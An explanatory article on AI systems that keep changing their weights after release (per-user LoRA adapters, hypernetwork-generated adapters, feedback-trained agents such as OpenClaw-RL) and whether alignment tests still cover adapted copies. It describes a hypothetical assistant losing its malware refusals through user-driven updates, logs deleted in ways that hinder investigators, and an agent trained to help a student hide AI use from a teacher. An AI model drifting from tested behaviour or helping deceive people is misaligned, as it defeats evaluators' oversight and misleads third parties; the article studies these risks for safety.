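# AI memory held in weights, and whether each adapted copy is a separate model for alignment claims

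## Weights, running copies and claims about alignment

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is an artificial neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. A large model has billions of weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random, and that learning is essentially the process of adjusting them during training until the network responds usefully. Individual weights mean little to a human reader. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples.

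Developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. Some systems keep changing their weights after release, using them to store a memory of what happened during use. A copy of such a system can therefore become different from the one its developer tested. This matters for alignment claims, which are statements that an AI system has certain values or reliably behaves in certain ways, such as refusing to write malware or not deceiving its users. The evidence for such a claim comes from tests on one set of weights, and the person relying on the claim may be using another.

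### One set of weights, many conversations

The base model is the finished, tested set of weights from which copies start. Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for an earlier stage, before a model has learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An instance is one running deployment of a model, with its own user, conversation and stored state. The context is the text the model reads when it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any documents the software has fetched. The context affects the output but does not change the weights.

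When a model with fixed weights answers a question, the computer reads the weights but does not change them, so one stored set can serve any number of conversations, provided that the software keeps their contexts apart. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, questions this practice but notes that it spreads the one-time cost of training over billions of user sessions. Shared weights also let a provider process many users' requests together in batches. Samuel Knoche notes in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that separate weights for each user would break this efficiency, so providers have a commercial reason for uniformity, apart from safety.

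Chatbots that seem to remember their users mostly do so without changing the weights. The software saves a summary of past conversations and inserts it into the context of the next one. Coding assistants similarly load a file of project notes. These methods may be enough. The essay on Patel's site describes the view that weight changes will be unnecessary if a context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) grows large enough to hold six months of experience on a job. Knoche takes the argument seriously but has doubts, because context windows remain limited and learning from context probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas a weight change could form new ones.

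Two instances with identical weights can behave differently because their contexts differ. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), count learning from context and learning from stored notes as forms of continual learning, and warn that both already disrupt conventional testing. There is still a reason to treat weights separately. As long as the weights are fixed, instances differ only in their input, and a tester who obtained that input could give it to the tested model and see the same range of responses. Once the weights have changed, there may be no input that makes the tested model respond as the changed copy does.

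### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, January 2026), Oxford AI researcher Fazl Barez described the usual development process. A developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it. To update the model, the developer collects feedback, then trains, evaluates and releases a new version. The model does not learn from its users between releases.

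Freezing is the step that is easy to overlook, and the value of the test depends on it. Barez takes the case of a government AI safety institute. The institute receives a model M from a developer, runs a set of tests on it and writes a report on its capabilities and risks. The developer then deploys M, and the report is informative because the M that people use is the M that the institute tested. With W₀ for the tested weights and P for some property that the tests looked for, such as refusing requests for malware, the reasoning runs:

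1. A model running on W₀ has property P.
2. Every instance in use runs on W₀.
3. Therefore every instance in use has property P.

The first line is never certain, because testers can try only a sample of the enormous number of possible inputs, and a model may fail on one that nobody tried. Users can't easily check the second line either, because companies disclose little about when they update their models, as Barez concedes. But if both lines hold, a single round of testing covers everyone. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the condition "temporal and user invariance", meaning that the same input yields the same distribution of outputs whoever asks and whenever they ask.

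Much besides safety reports depends on the second line. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on updating released models, lists what accumulates around a set of weights after its developer publishes it: a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour, integration tests by firms that built products on it, and increasingly a sign-off from an outside body. All of these refer to that particular set of weights, so the paper identifies "loss of certification", rather than computing time, as the main drawback of later learning. Gabe Goodhart, an architect of open AI systems at IBM, makes a similar point in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust." *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the CoLLAS conference on lifelong learning, points out that many methods for producing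 aligned behaviour, including training on human feedback, also presuppose a single static base model.

### An adapted copy in symbols

A copy whose weights have changed can be written as the base weights plus a difference:

W(u, t) = W₀ + Δ(u, t)

Here u stands for the user, or group of users, whose experience the copy has absorbed, and t for the time. Δ (delta) is the accumulated change, a list as long as W₀ with a zero for every weight that has not changed. If a weight is 0.191 in the base model and 0.194 in one user's copy a month later, its entry in Δ is 0.003. Some designs leave the base weights unchanged and attach an adapter, a small set of added parameters that alters the model's behaviour. Δ is then the adapter's net effect. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common type of adapter, that effect is the product of two thin matrices. If a design has a special memory module, W₀ includes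 the module's values at release.

A model with weights W responds to a request x in context c by sampling an output y from a probability distribution, p(y | x, c, W). The weights W are the sum of W₀, the weights that were tested, and Δ, any later change to them. In a frozen model, Δ is always zero for every user, so all outputs come from p(y | x, c, W₀), the distribution that the testers sampled. Once Δ is not zero for a user, that user's outputs come from p(y | x, c, W₀ + Δ).

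Line 1 of the three-line argument still holds, since the report correctly describes W₀, but line 2 is now false. Line 3 may still be true, because the changed copy may refuse malware requests exactly as the base model did, but the test is no longer sufficient reason to believe it. To restore the argument, line 2 needs to be replaced with a premise such as "for every change Δ that the update rule can produce, a model running on W₀ + Δ still has P." The update rule is the whole procedure that turns experience into a weight change, including any filters on the data and any limits on step size. Because the new premise is about this procedure, testing W₀ alone cannot establish it.

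The share of weights changed is a poor measure of the change in behaviour, so a small Δ may not settle whether an adapted copy is a separate model for alignment claims. In a demonstration described in a November 2026 blog post by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. This was a deliberate repair of a known fault, so it is weak evidence of how far ordinary use would move a model, and the edited models in the post were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Changing many weights can also leave behaviour the same. For example, swapping the positions of units within a layer, along with their connections, alters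 many entries in the list of weights but none of the outputs.

Barez gives a hypothetical example of how P might be lost unintentionally. CodeBot, a coding assistant, updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release it refuses to write malware. Some users object to refusals, explaining that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the update rule rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns that an objection usually comes from someone with a legitimate purpose, and over thousands of interactions it refuses less. The example doesn't measure how likely or how fast such a shift would be, but the mechanism is plausible because training in refusal and training in programming alter the same weights, with no separation between them.

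Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour when new training overwrites the weights that carried them. According to Transformer, researchers first observed it in very small networks more than 35 years ago. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives it as the reason current language models remain largely static, and warns that a safe model could accidentally lose its safety training this way. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), is less pessimistic about forgetting in general, citing recent work in which knowledge of earlier tasks often survived inside the network even though performance had dropped. That would make lost behaviour easier to recover, but it would not help a person using the copy in the meantime.

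### Four questions for every design

The replacement premise is far easier to defend for some systems that change their weights than for others. The answers to four questions distinguish these systems.

Designs differ in which weights can change. Titans, a research design from Google, has a small memory module that updates while the model reads, and the core of the model stays frozen. In Hope, a later design by the same group, almost all the parameters can change during a session, as Knoche describes. If only the module changes, a tester knows where to look, but the effects may still be widespread because the module's output feeds into everything the model says afterward.

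Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish systems that learn separately for each user from those that pool users' experience into a single model. With separate learning, Δ depends on u, so a million users may have a million different sets of weights, too many to test one by one. With pooled learning, all users share one set of weights, which a tester can examine as before, but it is no longer W₀ and will change again with the next update. Pooling also means that one user's influence on the weights reaches all the others.

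Adaptation methods differ in how long their changes last. Continual learning continues after release, and its results persist. It can also work through stored text, but the kind discussed here keeps its results in the weights. Test-time training changes some weights while the model handles a particular input, such as a long document, and usually discards the change afterwards. Discarding it resets the weight change Δ to zero, so errors cannot build up from one task to the next. During the task, however, the user is still relying on weights that nobody tested.

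Drift is the growing difference in behaviour between an adapted copy and the tested base model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay on continual learning in AI agents, calls updates unbounded if they allow a system to drift arbitrarily far from the version that was extensively tested. A bounded update is one whose possible distance from the tested base model is limited by design. The essay treats the distinction as a matter of degree and expresses the hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the general public. *In-Cell Learning* gives an example of a strict bound, offering a proof that the parameter values its training can reach all lie inside a fixed set. Because such a proof covers only parameter values, an alignment claim also requires evidence that every setting within the limit behaves acceptably, and the 0.016% edit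 is a reason not to assume that nearby settings behave alike.

### A changed copy and a different model

In everyday usage, a model has a version name, such as GPT-4-0613, that refers to one set of weights. With continual learning, there are no clear gaps between versions. Barez asks whether a model is a new version after one million interactions with users, or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. Some researchers already treat a changed copy as a model in its own right. In the preprint behind The Rio Times headline, a language model edited its own weights, and the researchers ask that a person approve every resulting "self-made model".

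Whether a weight change turns an instance into a distinct model does not settle whether alignment claims about the base model still apply to it. If a model is defined as its exact list of weights, any nonzero Δ produces a new one. A system that learns from each of its users would then produce new models constantly, though most of them may behave just as the base model did in every respect the tests covered. Under a looser standard, a copy remains the same model through gradual change, so it could still count as the same model after it had stopped refusing what the base model refused.

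## One adapter for each user

Giving each user an adapter is the simplest way to vary the weights between users. The adapter is a small file that stores what the system has learned about a user, as a compressed form of that user's Δ. Its small size makes the design affordable, but also makes it tempting to treat every copy as the same model.

### The arithmetic of a low-rank adapter

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables called matrices. At each layer the model represents the text as lists of numbers, and it multiplies each list x by a matrix W to obtain the output Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new examples, may change every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change needed to adapt a model is much simpler than the matrix itself. They therefore froze W and restricted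 the change to the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, often 8 or less. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. For an input x, the output is W′x = Wx + B(Ax). Matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a correction to the output. With rank 8, the correction at each matrix depends on only eight features of the input.

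Training adjusts A and B and leaves W unchanged. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and a new user's copy computes exactly what the base model does. The user's copy begins to differ from the tested model after the first training step.

The adapter sizes below are for a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters. They are based on an adapter that modifies two matrices in each of 32 layers and stores each number in two bytes.

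| Item | Numbers to store | Space at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One full matrix, 4096 × 4096 | 16,777,216 | 33.6 MB |
| Rank-8 adapter for that matrix, 2 × 4096 × 8 | 65,536 | 0.13 MB |
| Adapter for 64 matrices | 4,194,304 | 8.4 MB |
| Adapters for a million users | 4.2 trillion | 8.4 TB |

A million full copies of the model would need about 14,000 TB, roughly 1,700 times as much as the adapters. The saving is larger for bigger models. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions would need 354 GB with LoRA, including the shared base model, and 35 TB as full copies.

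A thin adapter can still change a model a great deal. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues trained an adapter of 0.3 million numbers for RoBERTa, an older language model. It averaged 87.2, against 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million weights. The rank limits how many directions a matrix can change in, but not how far it can move, because the formula doesn't cap the entries of A and B. An alignment claim therefore can't treat an update as bounded in size just because it uses LoRA.

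### Training an adapter on one person's history

Later work on personal adapters generally starts from a method called One PEFT Per User. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of techniques that includes LoRA. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. They wanted people to own their personalized models instead of sending their histories to a central provider with every request. They also expected an adapter to capture a person's habits better than a few past examples pasted into the context, which can distract a model when they have little to do with the question.

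The method has two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for a task, such as tagging movies, on data from other people, and merged the result into the base weights. With W₁ for these task-adapted weights, the second stage froze W₁ and trained a separate adapter on each user's own history. The training looked for the matrices A and B that make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(y | x, W₁ + BA)

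The sum runs over the pairs in the user's history, where x is a past input, such as a movie description, and y is the user's response, such as the tag they chose. Where a history held no such pairs, only old tweets for instance, the adapter learned to predict the next piece of text. The sum measures only how probable the user's past responses are, and it falls as they become more probable. It has no term for keeping the base model's other behaviour, such as its refusals, so minimising it doesn't ensure that behaviour survives.

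Tan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalization. For each task they took the 100 users with the longest histories. The table compares different kinds of memory on four of the tasks. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated text shares with the text the user wrote.

| Task and measure | No personal data | One past item in the context | Adapter | Both |
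|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tagging, accuracy | 0.478 | 0.587 | 0.600 | 0.626 |
| News categories, accuracy | 0.787 | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.823 |
| Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.476 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.522 |
| Tweet paraphrasing, ROUGE-1 | 0.527 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

The adapter helped on all four of these tasks, but a single retrieved item of text did better on two of them, and using both did best on every task. The adapter had a clearer advantage when the researchers kept only the 100 items in each history that were least relevant to the question. On a task that asks which of two papers an author would cite, accuracy with retrieval fell from 0.659 to 0.626, below the score with no personal data, while the adapter stayed at 0.683. In the movie task, one user often chose the tag "based on a book". Retrieval brought up the wrong past items and the model answered incorrectly, while the adapter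 had learned the habit from the user's whole history.

The experiments give little evidence of how far such a copy drifts in other respects. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that each user did only one narrow task and that a person's interests may change or conflict over time. None of the seven tasks involves a request that a model ought to refuse. An adapter trained on one person's email, programming and medical questions could alter far more of the behaviour that a safety test had covered.

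The researchers also compared different users' adapters by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity generally ranged from 0.4 to 0.7. The adapters, each about a million numbers, therefore overlapped considerably, probably in part because they all did the same task.

### Adapters written by a second network

Training an adapter for each user takes computing time, and the provider has to repeat it as the user's habits change. In October 2025, several of the same researchers replaced this training with a single pass through a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights for another network. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) named the method Profile-to-PEFT in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*.

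The base model summarizes the user's history as a short text. The software adds a few past interactions that resemble the current request, and a separate model converts this profile into a list of numbers. For each position in the base model that needs an adapter, the hypernetwork receives the list and a label for that position, and produces the matrices A and B.

To train the hypernetwork, the researchers split each person's history into an earlier and a later part. The hypernetwork generated an adapter from the earlier part, and the researchers measured how well the base model with that adapter predicted the later part. They used the errors to adjust the hypernetwork but left the base model unchanged. After training on many people, the hypernetwork could generate adapters for people outside the training data.

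On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Profile-to-PEFT reached an average accuracy of 0.580 on classification tasks, compared with 0.568 for individually trained adapters and 0.505 for the unmodified base model. The individually trained adapters scored higher on some tasks, including news categorization (0.781 against 0.716). Putting a user's full history in the context scored almost as well on average, at 0.575, but took about 462 milliseconds per request instead of 40. According to Tan and colleagues, personalizing a model with the hypernetwork was 33 times faster than training an adapter.

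The method can give one person many adapted models. The profile includes interactions chosen to match the current request, so the hypernetwork can generate a different adapter for each question. The change Δ then depends on the request as well as on the user and the time, and one person may use dozens of sets of weights in an afternoon.

Profile-to-PEFT makes the adapted copies easier to test as a group. One PEFT Per User produces each adapter through an open-ended training run on whatever the person's history contains, while Profile-to-PEFT uses a fixed network. A tester can feed that network thousands of invented profiles, including hostile ones, and examine the resulting adapters. This would not prove that every possible profile leads to an acceptable copy, but it would provide evidence about the procedure that all users share.

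*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) describes a version from Google that runs on the phone itself. Training an adapter takes far more memory than running a model, and high-end phones have only 12 to 16 GB in total. The phone's existing language model therefore reads eight examples of the user's writing, and small added networks turn the result into an adapter. For Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion parameters, the added networks had 14.1 million parameters and the finished rank-4 adapter had 630,272, or about 1.3 MB at 16 bits. The phone can delete the added networks once it has the adapter.

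The researchers compared personal adapters with one adapter shared by everyone. For product reviews written in the user's style, personal adapters raised the average ROUGE-1 score from 33.06 to 34.08, and 77% of users got a better score. For titles of scholarly articles, the gain was smaller, from 41.23 to 41.74, and only 55% of users benefited. Individually trained adapters did slightly worse than generated ones on both tasks, though they had only eight examples and two training steps.

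Augenstein and colleagues checked whether the adapters were personal by giving each user an adapter made from somebody else's reviews. The average score fell to 31.93, lower than with the shared adapter. The differences in score were small, but the generated weights evidently carried information about a particular person. The researchers expect the method to work poorly for people who write unlike anyone in the training data, and they suggest that only individual training would help such users much.

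On-device personalization also limits who can test a copy. The developer can test the hypernetwork before shipping it, but the finished adapter exists only on the user's phone. Outside testers can't examine the exact weights the user relies on unless the phone uploads them, which would give up much of the privacy that motivated the design.

### How much of an adapter is personal

Storing a complete adapter for each user wastes space if the adapters overlap. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (October 2026), Sui, Malla and colleagues from Samsung Semiconductor and Rice University measured the overlap and built a system around it.

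The researchers trained ordinary personal adapters and looked for directions of change that many of them shared. They derived 32 such directions, out of a possible 4,096, from one group of users. These accounted for 54.1% to 67.9% of the energy (roughly, the squared size) of adapters for people outside the group, compared with 0.78% for random directions. Part of the overlap had nothing to do with real people, since directions derived from random partitions of matching size also captured a good deal of the energy. Directions from real users captured 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points more.

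The usefulness of a direction also varied from one request to the next. Differences between requests from the same user accounted for 82.7% of the variation in how much the shared directions helped on the movie task, and 61.3% on the news task. A fixed adapter cannot adjust to these differences because it applies the same change to all of a user's requests.

The resulting system, LINEUP, keeps a shared bank of 32 small adapters, which the researchers call factors. They trained the factors jointly on data from many users and then froze them. When a request arrives, the system uses the person's history to pick candidate factors and the wording of the request to weight them. Four factors are active at a time. For each matrix that the system adapts, the combined change is

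D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄

where the F's are the active factors and the w's are positive weights that add up to 1. The system then makes a second, smaller correction, this time to the numbers passing through the model instead of to its weights. A code of eight numbers, fitted to the user's history, controls this correction. Those eight numbers are the only parameters that the system trains for an individual user, against 4.19 million in a private adapter.

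LINEUP had the best average score on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks. On movie tagging, its accuracy was 0.645, compared with 0.619 for private adapters and 0.470 for the task-adapted model without personalization. Most of the gain came from the shared factors, since accuracy was still 0.634 without the eight-number code. Sui and colleagues put the total storage for 1,024 users at 151.2 MB, compared with 8.60 GB for private adapters. Each additional user adds 16 bytes, so a million users would need less than 170 MB. That figure counts only the parameters, not the users' histories, which also affect the choice of factors.

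These results weaken the idea that each user has a separate model. Users with similar histories may draw on the same factors, and the same user may get different combinations of factors for different requests. The personal part is mostly a record of what the user has done, which steers a mechanism that all users share. But the tests covered one task at a time, so they don't show that 32 factors would be enough for a general assistant.

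The form of the sum matters more for alignment claims than the storage does. Since the w's are positive and add up to 1, every D is a weighted average of factors that the developer fixed in advance, and no user's history can push D outside the region those factors enclose. Sui and colleagues also prove a limit on how far training can move the eight-number code from its starting value. LINEUP therefore comes close to a bounded update, although its designers were trying to save space and avoid fitting noise. The bound narrows what a developer would need to test before release. The developer could test all 32 factors and a large sample of their combinations, but an untested combination might still behave badly even if each of its factors behaves well.

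A small study of writing style gives another reason to doubt that a personal adapter always learns much that is specific to its user. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) describes a program that trains a rank-8 adapter to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs in the user's own style. In a test on one author's scientific papers, the rewritten text lost some of its machine-like phrasing, but a classifier trained to recognize the author gave it a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53, barely above chance. The adapter had mostly learned to make prose sound less artificial, which would be useful to any user. Because the test covered only one author, the result may not hold for others.

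### Thousands of adapters on one base

Samuel Knoche warns that separate weights for each user would make batching inefficient. This applies fully to separate copies of the whole model, but much less to adapters, because most of the computation is the same for all users.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that serves many users' adapters with one shared base model. For each request, the server needs Wx + B(Ax), where W is a weight matrix in the base model, x is the input, and A and B are the user's adapter matrices. The system calculates Wx for all the requests in a batch together, then calculates B(Ax) separately for each request. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the shared term takes 16.8 million multiplications per word fragment, and a rank-8 adapter's term takes 65,536. The system keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies to the graphics processor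 only those that the current batch needs.

On one processor, a 7-billion-parameter model handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. When each adapter was instead merged into its own complete copy of the model, the processor handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100. Merging was faster only when the server had a single adapter.

Engineers have continued to lower the cost of serving separate adapters. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes servers that accept new requests and remove finished ones while the model is generating text, with each request using a different adapter. *Scute* (November 2026) covers adapter types smaller than LoRA, at a few megabytes each. Its system held adapters for 1,024 customers on one workstation card. At eight requests per second, it met the response-time target for 82% of requests, compared with 9% for the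 standard software. At this scale, computing costs no longer rule out a different set of weights for each person.

### Who has weights of their own

The fact that a server can handle thousands of adapters does not show that thousands of people have one. Engineers who write about such servers usually speak of tenants, which *EpiLoRA* (2026) defines as the users or applications that bring their own adapter. A tenant could be a company whose staff all share one adapter. In the corporate systems that *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) surveys, each of the thousands of adapters on a shared base model serves a subject area, such as law or finance, rather than an individual.

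The clearest evidence of commercial use concerns services for developers. *EpiLoRA* reports that several services now train adapters for many users on shared base models, citing Thinking Machines Lab and Mind Lab. Their customers change the weights deliberately and presumably know that they are no longer running the base model, but someone whose assistant adapts in the background may not realize this.

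Augenstein and colleagues note that Android's AICore, the component that lets apps use the phone's built-in language model, supports LoRA adapters. Their method of producing an adapter for each owner is still research, and they name further work on privacy as a step toward production. A few programs already train personal weights on the user's own computer, including Chakravorty's rewriting tool and Panza, an email assistant that combines fine-tuning with retrieved messages. People have to install these themselves, and neither is a mass-market product.

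No chatbot with a large audience has been confirmed to keep a separate adapter for each user in addition to saved text. As of late 2026, per-user weights are therefore best regarded as a technique that works, is cheap enough to deploy, and is established among developers, but has little visible use among the general public.

### Taking an adapter off

An adapter has a safety advantage over most other ways of storing memory in weights because an operator can remove it. In a system such as S-LoRA, the base weights W₀ never change, so if the server leaves out the term B(Ax), the next answer comes from the base model exactly as tested. An operator who discovers that one user's copy has started to misbehave can return that user to the base model at once, without retraining anything or affecting other users.

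Hu and colleagues point out that when an adapter is merged into the weights, software can switch tasks by subtracting BA and adding another product. In exact arithmetic, subtracting BA recovers W, but computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, W is 1.00 and the adapter adds 0.004. The sum, 1.004, rounds to 1.00, and subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996 instead of the original 1.00. Repeated switching could accumulate such errors, so an operator who wants the tested model back should reload a saved copy.

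The effect of removing a personal adapter also depends on the model it was trained on. One PEFT Per User merged a task adapter into the base model before training any personal adapters. Removing a personal adapter therefore restores the task-adapted model, W₁, which may differ from the model that the developer tested and released.

Designs that share parts between users weaken removability further. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) discusses methods that save memory by compressing many people's adapters into a common basis. Adding or removing a user then means recalculating the basis, which takes more work as the number of users grows. The basis is also derived from private adapters, which raises doubts about whether customers' data stays separate. LINEUP avoids this recalculation for new users, because fitting their eight numbers leaves the shared factors unchanged. Removing someone whose data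 trained those factors is harder.

Removing the adapter also doesn't undo what the adapted copy has already done. Its answers may remain in the conversation or in saved notes, and the restored base model will process them as part of its context.

### One model with many parts, or many models

The argument for counting each adapted copy as a separate model starts with the weights that produce its outputs, W + BA, which differ from the base model's W. Merging BA into W gives an ordinary model file the same size as the base, which Sheng and colleagues describe as a new model. The GLUE scores suggest that an adapter can change performance as much as full fine-tuning can, and a tester would probably not apply the base model's safety report to a fully fine-tuned model without checking that model too. An adapter with that much influence could weaken refusals as well as teach a writing style.

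On the other view, there is one model, and each user has a removable part. The base does nearly all the calculation, and the adapter can't answer anything without it. A 4.2-million-parameter adapter is about 0.06% the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. Updating the base changes the output for every user. On this view, an adapter is more like a file of personal settings than a separate model, and LINEUP's eight numbers per user make that comparison seem apt.

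The small percentage of weights changed is the weakest part of that case, since GPT-6 Astra's repair of a small model changed an even smaller share and had a large effect. Removability is a better argument, but an operator's ability to remove the adapter later doesn't change which weights produce the user's answers now.

The way an adapter is stored also doesn't determine whether the adapted copy is a separate model. Because (W + BA)x equals Wx + B(Ax), merged and attached adapters give the same answers apart from rounding. If merging created a new model and attaching did not, an alignment claim could lapse because an engineer changed a file format, even though the answers stayed the same. A sensible rule has to treat the two alike, so the original test doesn't cover a copy with an attached adapter any more than it covers one with a merged adapter.

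That supports the separate-model view for old evidence, but the one-model view is more helpful for gathering new evidence. Because everyone shares the same base, a tester can run a request with and without a person's adapter and attribute the difference to the adapter. Where a hypernetwork or a bank of factors produces all the copies, the tester can also study that shared mechanism before anyone uses it, and an alignment claim could reasonably extend to the range of copies it produces. This doesn't work for individually trained adapters, because each user's history can change the model in a different way. A claim that covers every user then needs either a limit built into the training or a check on each adapter before use.

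## Agents whose weights keep learning from one owner

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by taking actions, such as reading files or running commands. A few experimental agents keep training the model while its owner works with it, and the owner's reactions determine what each update rewards. A developer who trains a personal adapter once can check it before its owner starts using it, but every update to one of these agents produces new weights that nobody has checked.

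*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. RL stands for reinforcement learning, training that makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

### From a reply to a weight change

Most assistants use a person's reply only as context for the next answer. Wang and colleagues also use it to judge the previous answer. If the owner asks the same question again, the first answer probably failed. A reply such as "you should have checked the file first" also shows what a better answer would have involved.

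The owner's device sends each request to a server, where the model answers it. Meanwhile, a second model, the judge, scores earlier answers, and a training program adjusts the first model's weights. None of these processes waits for the others, so the weights can change without interrupting the owner's work. The system trains on the agent's main responses but not on side requests, such as tidying the agent's stored notes.

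In the simpler of two training methods, the judge reads an answer and what came next, either the owner's message or the result of a command. It scores the answer +1 (good), −1 (bad) or 0 (unclear). Training then makes answers scored +1 more probable and those scored −1 less probable.

A technique called clipping restrains each update by removing any training benefit from making an output more than 28% more probable or more than 20% less probable. But the limit resets with each update, so an output that became 28% more probable in each of 16 updates would end up about 52 times as probable as at the start.

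The method can also include a penalty that grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of a reference version. Wang and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their experiments with personal agents, so nothing in the training pulled the agent back toward the tested model. Without the penalty, the design is an example of unbounded updating.

The system deletes its conversation logs each time the weights change, so that a log always belongs to one version of the model. An investigator who noticed a change in behaviour would struggle to find the conversations that caused it, unless the owner had kept a copy of the logs.

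### Learning from hindsight

A score of −1 marks an answer as bad without showing which part was at fault. The second method, hindsight-guided on-policy distillation, uses more of the owner's reply. Distillation means training one model to match the output probabilities of another. Here the "other" model is the same model with a hint added to its context. "On-policy" means that the training text is what the model itself wrote, and the hindsight comes from the owner's reaction. The method works as follows:

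1. The judge reads the answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences.
2. The system can run the judge several times. It discards hints of ten characters or fewer and picks the longest of the rest. If no hint is left, it leaves the exchange out of this part of the training.
3. The system adds the hint to the owner's original message, as if the owner had included it from the start.
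4. The model reads the extended message and calculates how probable each word fragment of its original answer would now be. It does not write a new answer.
5. Training makes a fragment more probable if the hint raised its probability, and less probable if the hint lowered it.

The size of the push for each fragment is

A = log p(fragment | message and hint) − log p(fragment | message)

where both probabilities also take into account the part of the answer that comes before the fragment. Suppose an owner complains that an answer looks machine-made, and the hint is to write casually without bold type. If the marks for bold type had a probability of 0.40 without the hint and 0.05 with it, A is the natural logarithm of 0.05/0.40, or about −2.1, and training makes those marks rarer. A casual "so" that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 gets a push of about +1.1.

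After enough of this training, the model tends to answer as if it had the hint even when it doesn't. A correction that would otherwise have lasted one conversation is now stored in the weights. The two methods can also be combined by adding the judge's score to A, with equal weight by default.

### The student who wants to hide the AI

Wang and colleagues tested the design on simulated owners. In the main experiment, a language model played a student who used OpenClaw for homework and did not want to be "found using AI". The homework came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model whose weights the system updated after every 16 training samples.

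The language model that played the student also scored how well the agent's first answer to each problem suited the student's preference. Before training, the average score over 36 problems was 0.17.

| Training method | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Distillation only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Training on the judge's score alone had little effect. Distillation worked better but started slowly, because only some replies contained a usable correction. With both methods, the agent stopped using bold type and step-by-step layouts and wrote its solutions in plain, chatty paragraphs. In one printed example, it gave the right answer before and after training, and only the style differed.

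A second simulated owner, a teacher, used OpenClaw to grade the AI-written homework and wanted specific, friendly comments. After 24 grading sessions, OpenClaw had gone from writing "Correct. Well done!" to writing a short paragraph that praised particular steps in the student's solution.

These results show that a small model can quickly learn an owner's preference. They are weaker evidence about real use, because no people took part and the same language model played the owner and awarded the scores. The scores also measure only the preference, not whether the agent became worse at mathematics, less honest in other conversations or less likely to refuse harmful requests.

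The student wanted a casual style to mislead a teacher. Such a style is not dishonest in itself, and the update rule cannot distinguish the student's motive from an ordinary wish for shorter answers. A revised version of the paper includes instructions for a more innocent student, who wants to understand the method and must not ask the AI to hide its help. Learning from the owner's reactions would serve either student equally well. The teacher's interests affect the student's agent only as far as the student cares about them.

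### Why learning is hard to accumulate

Sixteen updates toward one preference is a short history compared with a year of working for someone, when an agent would have to learn many things in sequence without losing the earlier ones. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) traces catastrophic forgetting to tasks sharing the same weights. Training on a mix of tasks can optimize the weights for all of them at once, but a personal agent receives its examples as they come. Those examples are also few and narrow, perhaps a single message that states a preference. Lin and colleagues warn that repeated training on such data is especially likely to damage a model's general abilities.

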